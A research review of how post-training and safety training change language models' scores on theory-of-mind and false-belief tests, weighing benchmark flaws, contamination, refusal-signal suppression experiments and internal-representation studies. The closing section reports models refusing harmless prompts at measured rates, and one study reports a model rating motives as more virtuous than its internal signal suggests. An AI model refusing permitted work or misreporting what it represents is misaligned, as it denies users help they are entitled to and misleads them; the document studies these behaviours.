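Training a model on questions that resemble a test shows how much it can gain from them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with small, instruction-tuned Qwen models in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They used 3,200 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, and the Hi-ToM questions involved chains of at most three people.

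The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from 24% to 86% on questions about four people after reinforcement learning, and to 88% after SFT. GPT-4o scored 46% on the same questions. On ToMi, which the training had not included, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55% to 74% after reinforcement learning, and to 81% after SFT.

The small models probably did not learn to follow chains of beliefs. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse", and they did not see it in the 7-billion-parameter models, which kept writing out who knew what. The success with longer chains is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule that Zhong and colleagues found in Hi-ToM works as well for four people as for three. A model that had learned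 the rule would need no further reasoning to handle the longer chains.

Zhong and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, a test that had failed their audit. The model's score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to 96%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to 34%. Reinforcement learning had much the same effect.

Training on OpenToM, which had passed, worked better. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning raised the model's score from 46% to 89% on OpenToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised its OpenToM score to 83% but lowered its ToMATO score to 56.8%. When the researchers changed a few words in the OpenToM stories so that the right answers flipped, the SFT model's score fell by 17 points and the reinforcement-learning model's score fell by 8.

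Better data and a better method taught the model something more general, but it still gained 43 points on one test and only 3 on another. A developer who includes false-belief puzzles in post-training could produce a model that scores far higher than its base model on a familiar test but is hardly better at telling what a new user believes.

### Passing a test and having the ability

Hu and colleagues describe two standards for having theory of mind and favor the stricter one, which depends on how a model reaches its answers. They illustrate why with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks at its reflection. Touching the dot on its own forehead is a sign of self-recognition. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass without recognizing itself, but this would not make the test invalid for children. Similarly,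 a false-belief test could be informative about children but not about language models.

Some people go further and hold that a language model cannot attribute beliefs at all, because it has no body or social life. They take a model's passing as proof that the test is bad. Others think that if behavior is good enough evidence for infants and apes, it should be good enough for machines. A 2022 paper by Trott and colleagues describes these views without endorsing any. It recommends a method from animal research, which is to vary the evidence that leads to the same mental state. For example, Sean doesn't know about the move if he is in another room, asleep or facing the wall. If a model answers correctly in all of these cases, a shortcut tied to one phrase is a less plausible explanation.

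This dispute matters less when comparing a base model with its post-trained version, because both sides can agree on whether post-training changed the ability without agreeing on what to call it. The stories must still vary, or a model that had only learned a new shortcut would seem to have improved.

A false-belief score is also weak evidence of other theory-of-mind abilities. In people, tests of these different abilities often correlate poorly with each other, and some don't reliably predict social behavior.

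### Which flaws affect a before-and-after comparison

Each of these flaws can make a single score misleading. The effect on a comparison is different, because

observed change = real change + (distortion of the post-trained model's score − distortion of the base model's score).

A flaw in a test creates a false difference between two models only when it affects them unequally. If contamination adds 10 points to both scores, for example, the difference between them stays the same.

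A test flaw that affects a model equally before and after post-training can still hide a real change in ability. Suppose both versions use a shortcut to answer 80% of a test's questions correctly, and only the other 20% require understanding beliefs. If post-training cuts accuracy on those questions by 30 points, from 90% to 60%, the overall score falls by only 6 points, from 98% to 92%.

| Flaw | Model it favors | Reason |
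|---|---|---|
| Test items in pretraining data | Neither, as a rule | Both models trained on them, though one may recall them more readily |
| Test items or close copies in post-training data | Post-trained | The base model never saw them |
| Open questions or multiple choice | Post-trained | Base models have had little practice at answering on request |
| No chat format | Base | Post-trained models are used to seeing one |
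| False-belief stories only | The one that leans more toward the original location | No true-belief stories to penalize the lean |
| Ending in "thinks", without true-belief stories | The one on which the word has more effect | The word hints at a false belief |
| Shortcuts | The one that uses them more | Probably the post-trained model if it trained on similar puzzles |
| Extra demands, such as reasoning about transparency | The one that handles them better | The score partly measures another skill |

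Trott and colleagues estimated the size of the bias for the chat format. They retested the 21 instruction-tuned models in their 2026 study, using each model's own chat format and a direct question instead of the unfinished sentence. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve. Because the format and the question changed together, the retest can't separate their effects. The direction of the bias also depends on the task, since the chat format made instruction-tuned models worse at predicting the human responses in Psych-201.

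Questions put base models at a disadvantage that is harder to measure but may be much larger. Zhong and colleagues started their training from instruct models because those could already follow instructions, but they found that base models reached the same accuracy on theory-of-mind questions with longer training. This suggests that a base model's low score can partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format, which further training can fix.

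The fairest design would give the base and post-trained models the same unfinished sentences, test the post-trained model again in its chat format, and report true-belief and false-belief stories separately. Few comparisons do all of this. In the others, a gain after post-training is more suspect than a loss, because question formats and contaminated post-training data both inflate the post-trained model's score. Leaving out the chat format lowers that score, but by less than three points on average in the one study that measured it. A considerably larger loss on both kinds of story would be hard to attribute to the test.

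## Scores on false-belief tests before and after post-training

Three studies from 2026 found that post-training raised at least some scores on false-belief tests, and one from 2025 found that it lowered them. The studies used different stories and asked their questions in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

Older work offers little evidence on how post-training affects false-belief scores. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3 answered at most 60% of ToMi's belief questions correctly, compared with 90% to 100% of its factual ones. The paper also tested InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, but only on social common sense, where it did about as well as GPT-3, which scored 55%.

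### Seventeen models, one set of stories

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open models from six families the 192 stories about moved objects, each ending in an unfinished sentence. They fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the model's size, its training, what the character knew and whether the unfinished sentence contained the word "thinks".

The log-odds of a correct answer were 0.33 higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57), and 0.74 higher for reasoning models than for base models (0.10 to 1.39). If a base model got half of its answers right, instruction tuning would raise its accuracy to 58% and reasoning training to 68%, assuming these average differences applied.

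These gains may not apply to all the stories. The regression lets the effect of training vary between kinds of story, and under the software's default settings, each of these figures would describe only false-belief stories ending in "thinks". The team appears to have used those settings. In the regression, leaving out "thinks" lowers a model's score by 1.11 in log-odds, yet across all the stories, the Olmo 2 base models averaged 64% without the word and 59% with it. The drop of 1.11 makes sense only if it refers to false-belief stories.

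On that reading, instruction tuning helped more on false-belief stories without "thinks", where its gain was 0.33 + 0.37 = 0.70. The extra 0.37 offset a third of the 1.11 that base models lose when the word is absent. Reasoning training had a negative effect both on false-belief stories without "thinks" (0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35) and on true-belief stories with it (0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19). Reasoning models would then have improved only where the wording already contained a hint to the answer.

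The evidence on reasoning models comes from only four models, two from Olmo 3 and two from Qwen 3, which explains the wide interval. The test also measured only the probability of the next word, so the models could not reason before answering. In ordinary use, they could first write out who saw what.

One strength of the study is that the team searched the Olmo models' training data for the stories. They first checked the index of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, for the addresses where the stories are published. They found seven matches, but the archived pages did not contain the stories. They then searched 437,000 post-training examples for Olmo 2 and 3 million for Olmo 3 for the exact text and found none of it. This makes memorized answers unlikely, but the search could have missed reworded versions, which Spiesberger and colleagues showed can also raise scores.

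Trott and colleagues tested 41 models on the same stories and found that instruction tuning made no significant difference to overall accuracy after accounting for model size and the amount of training text. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 shared the top of their ranking.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Trott and colleagues had only one accuracy score per model, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Only 48 of the 192 stories combine a false belief with a last sentence that lacks "thinks", so a gain of 20 points on those would raise the overall score by 5 points.

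### Olmo 2 after each stage

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also followed Olmo 2 through its training. The table gives the accuracy of the base models at the end of pretraining.

| Kind of story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, without "thinks" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, with "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, without "thinks" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
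| True belief, with "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

Without the word "thinks", the 7B model names the object's new location almost every time, so it gets every true-belief story right and nearly every false-belief story wrong. With "thinks", the 13B model is just as strongly biased toward the original location.

Post-training improved the smaller models' scores on false-belief stories, mainly through SFT and DPO. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not credit RLVR with any further gain. The 32B model improved least, but it had little room to improve. On true-belief stories, post-training mostly made no difference, but the 1B model got worse at stories without the word "thinks", and the 32B model got markedly worse overall.

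The drop in the 32B model's score reflects a real fault. The model does well on false-belief stories but increasingly badly on true-belief ones, so it has become too ready to assume that people are mistaken. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that a model this large has learned the general pattern of false-belief stories and applies it whether or not the details fit. The model would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

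Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested the three smaller Olmo 2 models on the same stories at many points in pretraining and after SFT, DPO and the final stage. The 13B model's accuracy barely changed between stages on stories with "thinks", but improved markedly on false-belief stories without the word. Rivière and colleagues consider these the most diagnostic of the four kinds, because the right answer differs from the object's actual location and no verb suggests a mistaken belief.

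This confirms the earlier finding but isn't independent evidence, because both teams gave the same stories to the same models. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one team's code, but gives little evidence about whether it would appear with other stories.

If the 13B model had simply started to favor the original location in general, its accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" would have fallen, but it stayed roughly the same. A shift limited to sentences without "thinks" is harder to rule out. The base model chose the new location in 90% of those true-belief stories, perhaps by wide margins, so its preference could have shifted somewhat without producing errors. Measuring the model's sensitivity to what the character knows, before and after post-training, would settle whether its preference shifted in this way.

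Post-training did not get rid of the "thinks" effect, which appears during pretraining. Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed this in the 7B Instruct model by recording how its internal activity differed between pairs of stories with and without "thinks". When they added that difference while the model read stories that lacked the word, it named the original location more often. Subtracting the difference while it read true-belief stories made its answers more accurate. For each scenario, the team computed the difference using the other 11, so the model was not just being given the answer to the story it was reading.

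Rivière and colleagues found odder mistakes in the 13B model at the end of the main phase of pretraining. When asked where the character who had moved the object thinks it is, the model favored the original location, though that character had just put it somewhere else. The model could usually name who moved the object, but not who had first put it down. The team asked these questions only of models still in pretraining. Asking the post-trained versions the same questions would help show whether their higher scores come from keeping better track of the story.

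### From 9% to 94%

The largest gain in any of these studies was on questions about beliefs about beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) includes items in which, for example, Ben believes that a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, while instruction-tuned models began to pass at about 7 billion.

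The base model nearly always gave the real color of the cup, so it was not guessing between the two colors, which would score 50%. Either it could not represent one person's belief about another's belief, or it could but was answering a simpler question.

To find out, the researchers changed the prompt. Adding worked examples hardly helped, and the base model reached only 11%. When a new prompt split the problem into two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, without giving a rule for choosing the answer, the 7B and 14B base models got 99% to 100% right. Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models had the necessary representations but did not combine them without being prompted to. On this view, instruction tuning changed what the model displays, and the jump to 94% does not prove that the base model lacked the underlying computation.

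One could object that the prompt removed the hard part of the task, since a model that has already stated that Ben believes the cup is blue can finish by repeating the color. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown base models combining the two steps without such help.

The evidence is better for the simpler case of one person's belief. A small part of the model's internal activity holds the believed color. Copying that part from a story about a red cup into one about a blue cup changed the answer from blue to red. The corresponding part of the instruction-tuned model matched the base model's about as closely as repeated measurements of a single model match each other, so tuning seems to have left this mechanism in place. Four worked examples also raised the base model's accuracy in this simpler case to at least 95%.

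The prompt format probably also accounts for part of the jump. The base model scored 9% when completing a plain sentence. The instruction-tuned model scored near chance in that format, and its 94% apparently comes from questions asked in chat format. With plain sentences for both models, the score would rise from 9% to around 50%, a change from giving the wrong answer to having no clear preference.

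These items also lack a true-belief control. The right answer is always the color stated as Ben's belief, so a model could pass by repeating it. A second set, about moved objects, has a similar weakness because the right answer is always the original place. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 97% on that set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 88% on the first set, scored only 57% to 65% on the second, and its answers depended largely on the order in which the story mentioned the two places.

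The change still matters to users, who will not break down every social situation into steps for an assistant and so benefit if it can do this unprompted. But the result is weak evidence that instruction tuning taught the model to understand beliefs about beliefs.

### The study that found a decline

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared five matched pairs, three from Llama and two from Mistral. Each question had two options, A and B. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct letter, divided by the combined probability it gave to A and B, so a model that gave both letters equal probability would score 0.5.

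The next table shows three of the five tests. The comprehension test had 20 factual questions, such as which room an object was in at the start of a story. The other two each had 80 questions about what a person who doesn't know an important fact will do next. In the test in the last column, someone such as a seller or company has usually kept the fact from that person.

| Model pair | Comprehension, base → post-trained | Unaware characters | Deceived characters |
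|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 → 0.583 | 0.456 → 0.335 | 0.539 → 0.428 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.561 → 0.846 | 0.339 → 0.223 | 0.361 → 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 → 0.812 | 0.286 → 0.310 | 0.383 → 0.338 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.647 → 0.760 | 0.342 → 0.341 | 0.412 → 0.342 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.662 → 0.862 | 0.336 → 0.333 | 0.411 → 0.302 |

Comprehension improved in all five pairs, but scores on deceived characters fell in all five, by 0.045 to 0.157. The middle column is less consistent, with two clear drops, two tiny ones and a small rise. Scores on the remaining two tests, understanding hints and recognizing irony, both rose in every pair except Llama 2. So the study does not show a general loss of social understanding.

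Neither contamination nor the missing chat format explains the difference well. Contamination is unlikely because the stories about unaware and deceived people became public in October 2024, after the release of all five pairs. Leaving out the chat format can put post-trained models at a disadvantage, but the researchers also left it out of the comprehension test, where the post-trained models did much better.

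Chance is harder to rule out. If scores in each pair had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have moved in the same direction one time in 16. The pairs are also related to one another and answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

The base models had already scored below 0.5 on unaware characters in all five pairs and on deceived characters in four. Post-training may only have raised the probability of answers the base models already rated more likely. Scores that started above 0.5 would then rise and those that started below it would fall, as happened in 18 of the 25 comparisons across the study's five tests. For example, Llama 3 8B's comprehension score rose from 0.561 to 0.846, while its score on deceived characters fell from 0.361 to 0.204. Five of the seven exceptions come from the test on hints, which has only 14 questions.

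Sharpening of this kind would not explain Llama 2, which started above 0.5 on deceived characters and ended below it. For the other four pairs, it would help to know how often the more probable letter was correct before and after post-training. If that rate hardly changed, post-training raised the probability of wrong answers the models already favored without causing many new errors.

### The responsible wrong answer

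The questions about unaware and deceived characters come from the dataset in *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). Each story has two sentences. One states a hidden fact, and the other describes a person acting without knowing it. The correct option is what that person would probably do next, and the wrong option is what they would do if they knew the fact.

Aoshima and Akiyama print one example from each set. In the first, a shopper named Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her cart, and the reader knows that its batch was recalled for a deadly allergen. The correct answer is that she pays for it, and the wrong one is that she tells the manager about the recall and refuses to buy it. In the second, Lisa has bought a herbal tea that can destroy the liver, a danger its maker doesn't disclose. She will presumably drink it to help her sleep, but in the wrong answer she returns it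 and reports the company.

Both wrong options describe the responsible thing to do. A model trained to steer people away from harm might choose them for that reason, even if it could tell that Emily and Lisa don't know about the danger. The drop in scores would then reflect a bias toward proper conduct, as in the normative account of how post-training changes predictions of behavior. Aoshima and Akiyama did not test this interpretation. They take their results to show that better reading comprehension does not necessarily improve theory of mind.

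Some of Gu and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. The researchers asked models whether the person was likely to know the hidden fact, as well as what the person would do. Llama 3.1 8B was right about the person's knowledge 88% of the time but about their behavior only 39% of the time. GPT-4o scored 96% and 50%. When the researchers included GPT-4o's own answer about what the person knew in the prompt, its score on behavior rose to 83%. A model can evidently recognize that someone is unaware of a fact and still predict that they will act on it.

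However, the true gap may be somewhat smaller than the measured one. The correct answer to the direct question is always that the person doesn't know, so a model biased toward answering "no" will score well. That may be why Llama 3.2 1B scored 92% and the larger 3B version only 62%.

The stories about healthcare products count against the interpretation. They involve some of the gravest risks, so a bias toward responsible conduct should make them especially hard. But Gu and colleagues found that models predicted behavior better in these stories than in most others. They suggest that safety training may make models more alert when health or drugs come up. This is also a guess, since they did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. It is also unclear why an alert model would expect Lisa to drink the tea.

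Another possibility is that the hidden fact influences the models' predictions because it has just appeared in the story. In one story, Emily's toolbox contains a venomous snake, and a neighbor sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance, and gave the dangerous snake in the toolbox as the reason. That prediction relies on something the reader knows but the neighbor doesn't. Post-training could make this error more common by increasing the weight models give to stated facts, which would also help them on comprehension questions.

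Stories in which a character would act less honorably if he knew the truth could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose an old coat in a charity shop has $5,000 sewn into its lining, and Dan tries it on and finds it too small. If he knew about the money, he might buy the coat and keep quiet. Since he doesn't, he will hang it back up. A model that tends to predict proper conduct should do well on this story, while a model that cannot ignore what it knows about the money should do badly. If models scored lower after post-training on both the coat story and the peanut butter story, that would count against the normative reading.

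### Which result holds up

The gain least affected by the known flaws is the mid-sized Olmo 2 models' improvement on false-belief stories without the word "thinks". Base and post-trained models completed the same sentences, in a format that if anything favored the base models. The stories balance the order in which they mention the two locations, and they include true-belief versions, on which these models' scores mostly held steady. The exact text was not in the post-training data. However, the gain rests on only 12 scenarios, and it is unclear whether the models became more sensitive to what the character had seen or whether a shift in preference happened to produce more correct answers. The average across the 17 models suggests that the gain extends beyond Olmo, though the training data of most other families could not be checked in the same way.

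The decline in Aoshima and Akiyama's study is weaker evidence about how well models track beliefs. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out in 2023 or 2024. More importantly, the questions are about what a person will do, and the correct answer always assumes the person is ignorant. The study has no matching stories in which Emily has heard about the recall, so a lower score could mean that a model has lost track of what she knows, that it favors answers in which people act responsibly, or that it has become more confident in an existing mistake. The study still adds to the evidence that post-training can worsen predictions of behavior.

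The best evidence that post-training harms belief attribution comes from a study that found improvement overall. Olmo 2 32B, the largest model in its family, got worse at recognizing that a character who had watched an object being moved knew where it was. The same controls support both this loss and the gain in the smaller models.

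## Whether safety training in particular impairs theory of mind

Safety examples are only a small share of post-training data, so changes in false-belief scores after post-training mostly reflect other kinds of training. Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety training in post-trained versions of three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, by suppressing the internal signal that leads each model to refuse harmful requests. Theory-of-mind scores did not change significantly, but the models became much more willing to attribute minds to chatbots, animals and themselves.

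A safety-tuned model might also fail a test without having lost any ability. It could work out what someone believes but be too cautious to say so, which can look the same as inability to a user.

### With and without the refusal signal

The models rated how much various things have feelings, intentions or minds of their own, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppressing refusal raised the average rating by 2.3 points for both chatbots and natural things such as the ocean, 2.1 for technology such as cars and robots, and 1.6 for animals. The models' ratings of their own consciousness, agency and similar traits rose by 2.1. Ratings of humans rose by only 0.7, but they started at about 7, so they had less room to rise.

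If the entanglement argument were right, suppressing refusal should also raise the models' theory-of-mind scores. Kim and colleagues checked this with three tests: MoToMQA (70 true-or-false statements about what characters in stories think and want), HI-ToM (200 questions) and SimpleToM (400 questions). They used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a comparison.

The team repeated most of this work in a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, July 2026). The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after suppressing refusal, with 95% intervals. The intervals for the original March study are calculated from its standard errors.

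| Test | March, reasoning first | March, answering directly | July, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.4 (−5.0 to 9.7) | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.5) | −1.4 (−6.0 to 3.2) |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 (−9.1 to 0.8) | +2.0 (−1.7 to 5.7) | +0.2 (−1.8 to 2.1) |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 (−2.4 to 3.9) | +0.3 (−1.4 to 2.1) | not tested |
| MMLU | +2.1 (−1.1 to 5.4) | +1.6 (−0.9 to 4.0) | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.7) |

The drop of 4.2 points on HI-ToM comes closest to statistical significance. The March paper reports a p-value of 0.063, though the standard error in its appendix implies about 0.10. But the entanglement argument predicts a rise, and the drop disappeared when the models answered without reasoning first.

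### How much harm the tests could have missed

A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are equal. The top of each interval is roughly the largest recovery the data allow. The March results allow a recovery of nearly 10 points on MoToMQA when the models reason first. The July results allow at most about 3 points on MoToMQA and 2 on HI-ToM. So if the refusal signal was impairing these models' theory of mind, the effect was probably small, at least when they answered directly.

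The averages could still hide differences between models. In March, with reasoning, the MoToMQA score rose by 10 points in Gemma 2 2B and fell by 8.6 in Llama 3 8B. Neither change is significant, since each was measured on only 70 statements.

These benchmarks also have known flaws. One is a shortcut in HI-ToM, but the three models averaged only about 40% on that benchmark, so they cannot have relied on the shortcut consistently. A bigger problem here is that some questions don't involve beliefs, such as the sample HI-ToM question in both papers, which asks where the grapes really are. These questions shrink any measured effect on belief tracking.

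The drop in scores that Aoshima and Akiyama found after post-training may reflect a preference for answers in which people act responsibly. If the refusal signal caused that preference, suppressing the signal should have raised SimpleToM scores, but they hardly changed. This suggests that the signal did not cause the preference, but the evidence is not strong, because the score combines questions about what characters will do with easier ones about what they know, which could partly hide a gain on the first kind.

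The experiment's main limitation is that suppressing refusal doesn't undo safety training, because the refusal signal is only one product of that training. If the training had also damaged the parts of the network that track beliefs, they would remain damaged with the signal turned off. The experiment therefore tests whether an active refusal signal interferes with reasoning about minds, but not whether safety training did lasting harm. Researchers could test for lasting harm by giving a false-belief test to models trained with and without safety examples, like those the Olmo 3 team compared on other benchmarks.

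The harm may once have been real. In the July paper, Kim and colleagues say that when they began the study, all the models they investigated did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release, which they attribute to better engineering. They give no figures for those earlier models, so the remark is a reason to test older models again but not much evidence on its own.

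In another July experiment, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity toward claiming to be conscious. The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.2 to 7.0, but their HI-ToM score fell by 6.8 points (interval 3.5 to 10.1). The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that the intervention did not impair theory of mind. The fall is again the opposite of what the entanglement argument implies, and it could be a side effect of disturbing the network. MMLU scores fell by only 2.1 points, but the researchers had chosen the strength of the push partly to protect those scores. At the least, the result casts doubt on their conclusion that a model's claims about its own mind are independent of its reasoning about other minds.

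### The angle between refusal and mind-attribution

Kim and colleagues also compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. They took pairs of contrasting replies, such as one that affirms and one that denies that a robot is conscious, and calculated the average difference in activity between them. This average difference is a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. They calculated one direction for mind-attribution, one for refusing rather than complying, which they call the safety direction, and one for theory of mind, based on correct versus incorrect answers on MoToMQA.

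Two directions are unrelated at 90°, partly aligned at smaller angles, and partly opposed at larger ones. In the model's last layer, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions widened from 97° in the base model to 122° after post-training, which means the model now represented saying that a robot is conscious as more like complying with a harmful request. The angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions changed from 85° to 77°, so those two remained nearly unrelated.

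The shift is smaller across the whole network than in the last layer. Averaged over all 32 layers, the angle for mind-attribution went from 100° to 110°, and the angle for theory of mind stayed at 86°. The mind-attribution shift is still clear, and it seems to be specific to minds. When the researchers replaced mental traits with physical ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed, they found no significant change.

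The unchanged angle for theory of mind is weaker evidence that the ability survived. In a space with this many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. The theory-of-mind direction may also represent the difference between true and false statements about a story, rather than anything specific to minds. Most importantly, an ability can get worse without its direction moving toward or away from the refusal direction. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so safety training may not have caused the shift in mind-attribution.

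### Less mind for animals

Kim and colleagues report that the post-trained models attribute less mind to animals than people do, with an average rating of 4.0 compared with 6.25 among 500 American adults. But the July paper's results for individual models are more complicated. The table gives the average ratings before and after suppressing refusal.

| Rated entity | People | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
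|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 6.23 → 6.63 | 3.02 → 5.99 | 2.92 → 4.12 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 5.65 → 6.41 | 0.75 → 4.54 | 0.83 → 2.16 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 4.84 → 5.78 | 0.82 → 3.81 | 0.01 → 1.25 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 5.73 → 6.52 | 0.76 → 4.66 | 0.41 → 1.61 |

Llama rated animals almost exactly as people did, so the shortfall comes entirely from the two Gemma models. On technology, the models' average (1.88) was close to people's (1.86) only because Llama's rating was far above people's and the Gemma models' ratings were well below.

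Suppressing refusal raised every rating in the table, which suggests that the refusal signal makes the models attribute less of a mind to animals. However, suppressing it may have made the models more willing to agree with almost anything, since their belief in vampires rose too, from 0.8 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Asking the models to rate a robot's durability, with and without the refusal signal, would help rule this out.

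Kim and colleagues worry that models that underrate animal minds could give too little weight to animals' interests. The concern is reasonable, although people's ratings don't show how much a fish feels. For user modeling, a model needs to recognize what a person believes about animals. If an owner says that her dog is jealous, an assistant can take account of her belief without sharing it.

### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

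The best-known case of apparent reluctance comes from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a faux pas test, in which someone makes a hurtful remark without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The test then asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

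The version of GPT-4 available in April 2023 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but it often replied that the story was unclear about whether Lisa knew, an answer scored as an error. The GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only 2 of 349 responses.

When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. A model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would also have passed. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, where the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as people's did. It answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases but only 6 of the faux pas cases.

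Llama 2 70B scored higher than people on the original test, but it failed to distinguish the neutral stories from those in which the speaker seemed to know. Its high score may have come from a bias toward answering that the speaker did not know.

Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. They suspect this caution came from training meant to stop the model from making things up, but they could not test this without a version of GPT-4 that lacked that training. Llama 2 70B was also a safety-tuned chat model, yet it never said it was unsure in the three-version test, so safety tuning does not always produce this kind of caution.

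It is also unclear whether GPT-4 made the inference before the researchers reworded the question, since asking which explanation is more likely could have prompted it. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, note that GPT's scores on the original question rose only marginally when Strachan and colleagues also gave credit for uncertain answers that considered the right explanation. If GPT-4 had usually made the inference but left it out, more of its answers might have hinted at it.

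In tests that Holl-Etten and colleagues ran in November 2023, GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on the adult version of the faux pas test. But across three tests of social understanding, it used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its responses, even with prompts designed to prevent vague answers. So hedging and correct inference can occur together. Both studies used a model that is now several generations old, so they don't show whether current models hold back in this way.

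### What a model represents and what it reports

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested a newer model more directly by comparing its internal activity with its answers. In their main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's motives from 1 to 6. When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated concern for others higher than people did, and rated self-interest and intent to harm the colleague lower.

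The model may have rated bad motives low because it was reluctant to speak ill of a whistleblower. To find out, Wu and Shi trained a simple detector for each motive on the model's internal activity as it processed short texts stating why someone had acted. They applied the detectors just before the model gave each rating. They put the ratings and the detector readings on a scale where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one. The table shows the results when the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic.

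| Motive | Internal signal | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The model's ratings of the two bad motives did not differ significantly from the internal signal, so the detectors found no suspicion that the ratings left out. Its ratings of the two good motives were well above the internal signal, so the model reported more virtue than it seemed to represent internally.

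The model could also recognize malice. When the researchers added a sentence giving the doctor a grudge against the colleague, the internal signal and the rating for intent to harm rose. In a separate test with a similar story, people explained in their own words why an employee had acted. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of the model's answers mentioned such a wish, but 55% to 93% did when the story gave the employee a grudge. The model seems to infer bad intentions only when given an explicit reason, whereas some people infer them without one.

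Neither inability nor reluctance alone explains this, and it may not come from safety training. Wu and Shi also tested the base model, but it hardly used the rating scale, so that comparison showed little. The base model's internal signal for intent to harm was no higher than the post-trained model's, so there is no sign that post-training reduced it. However, the detectors used to measure this signal can miss information that the model stores in other ways.

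Four recent Claude models showed a similar pattern in their ratings, though outsiders cannot check their internal activity. The story does not state the doctor's motives, so people's ratings cannot serve as the correct answer. The study does show that a model may attribute better motives to someone than people do, which could mislead a user who asks it to interpret a colleague's behavior.

### Refusals of harmless requests

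A model that refuses a harmless request may have misread the user's intention. If someone asks how to kill a frozen program, for example, a model might think she wants help with violence. It might also understand what she wants but refuse because her words resemble requests it has learned to turn down.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured refusals in six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused between 15% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 45% (Claude Haiku 4.5). These prompts were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users should get far fewer refusals.

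Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. Across 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful, a filter stopped 794 requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. The requests stopped by the filter can't be used to judge whether the model understood the user.

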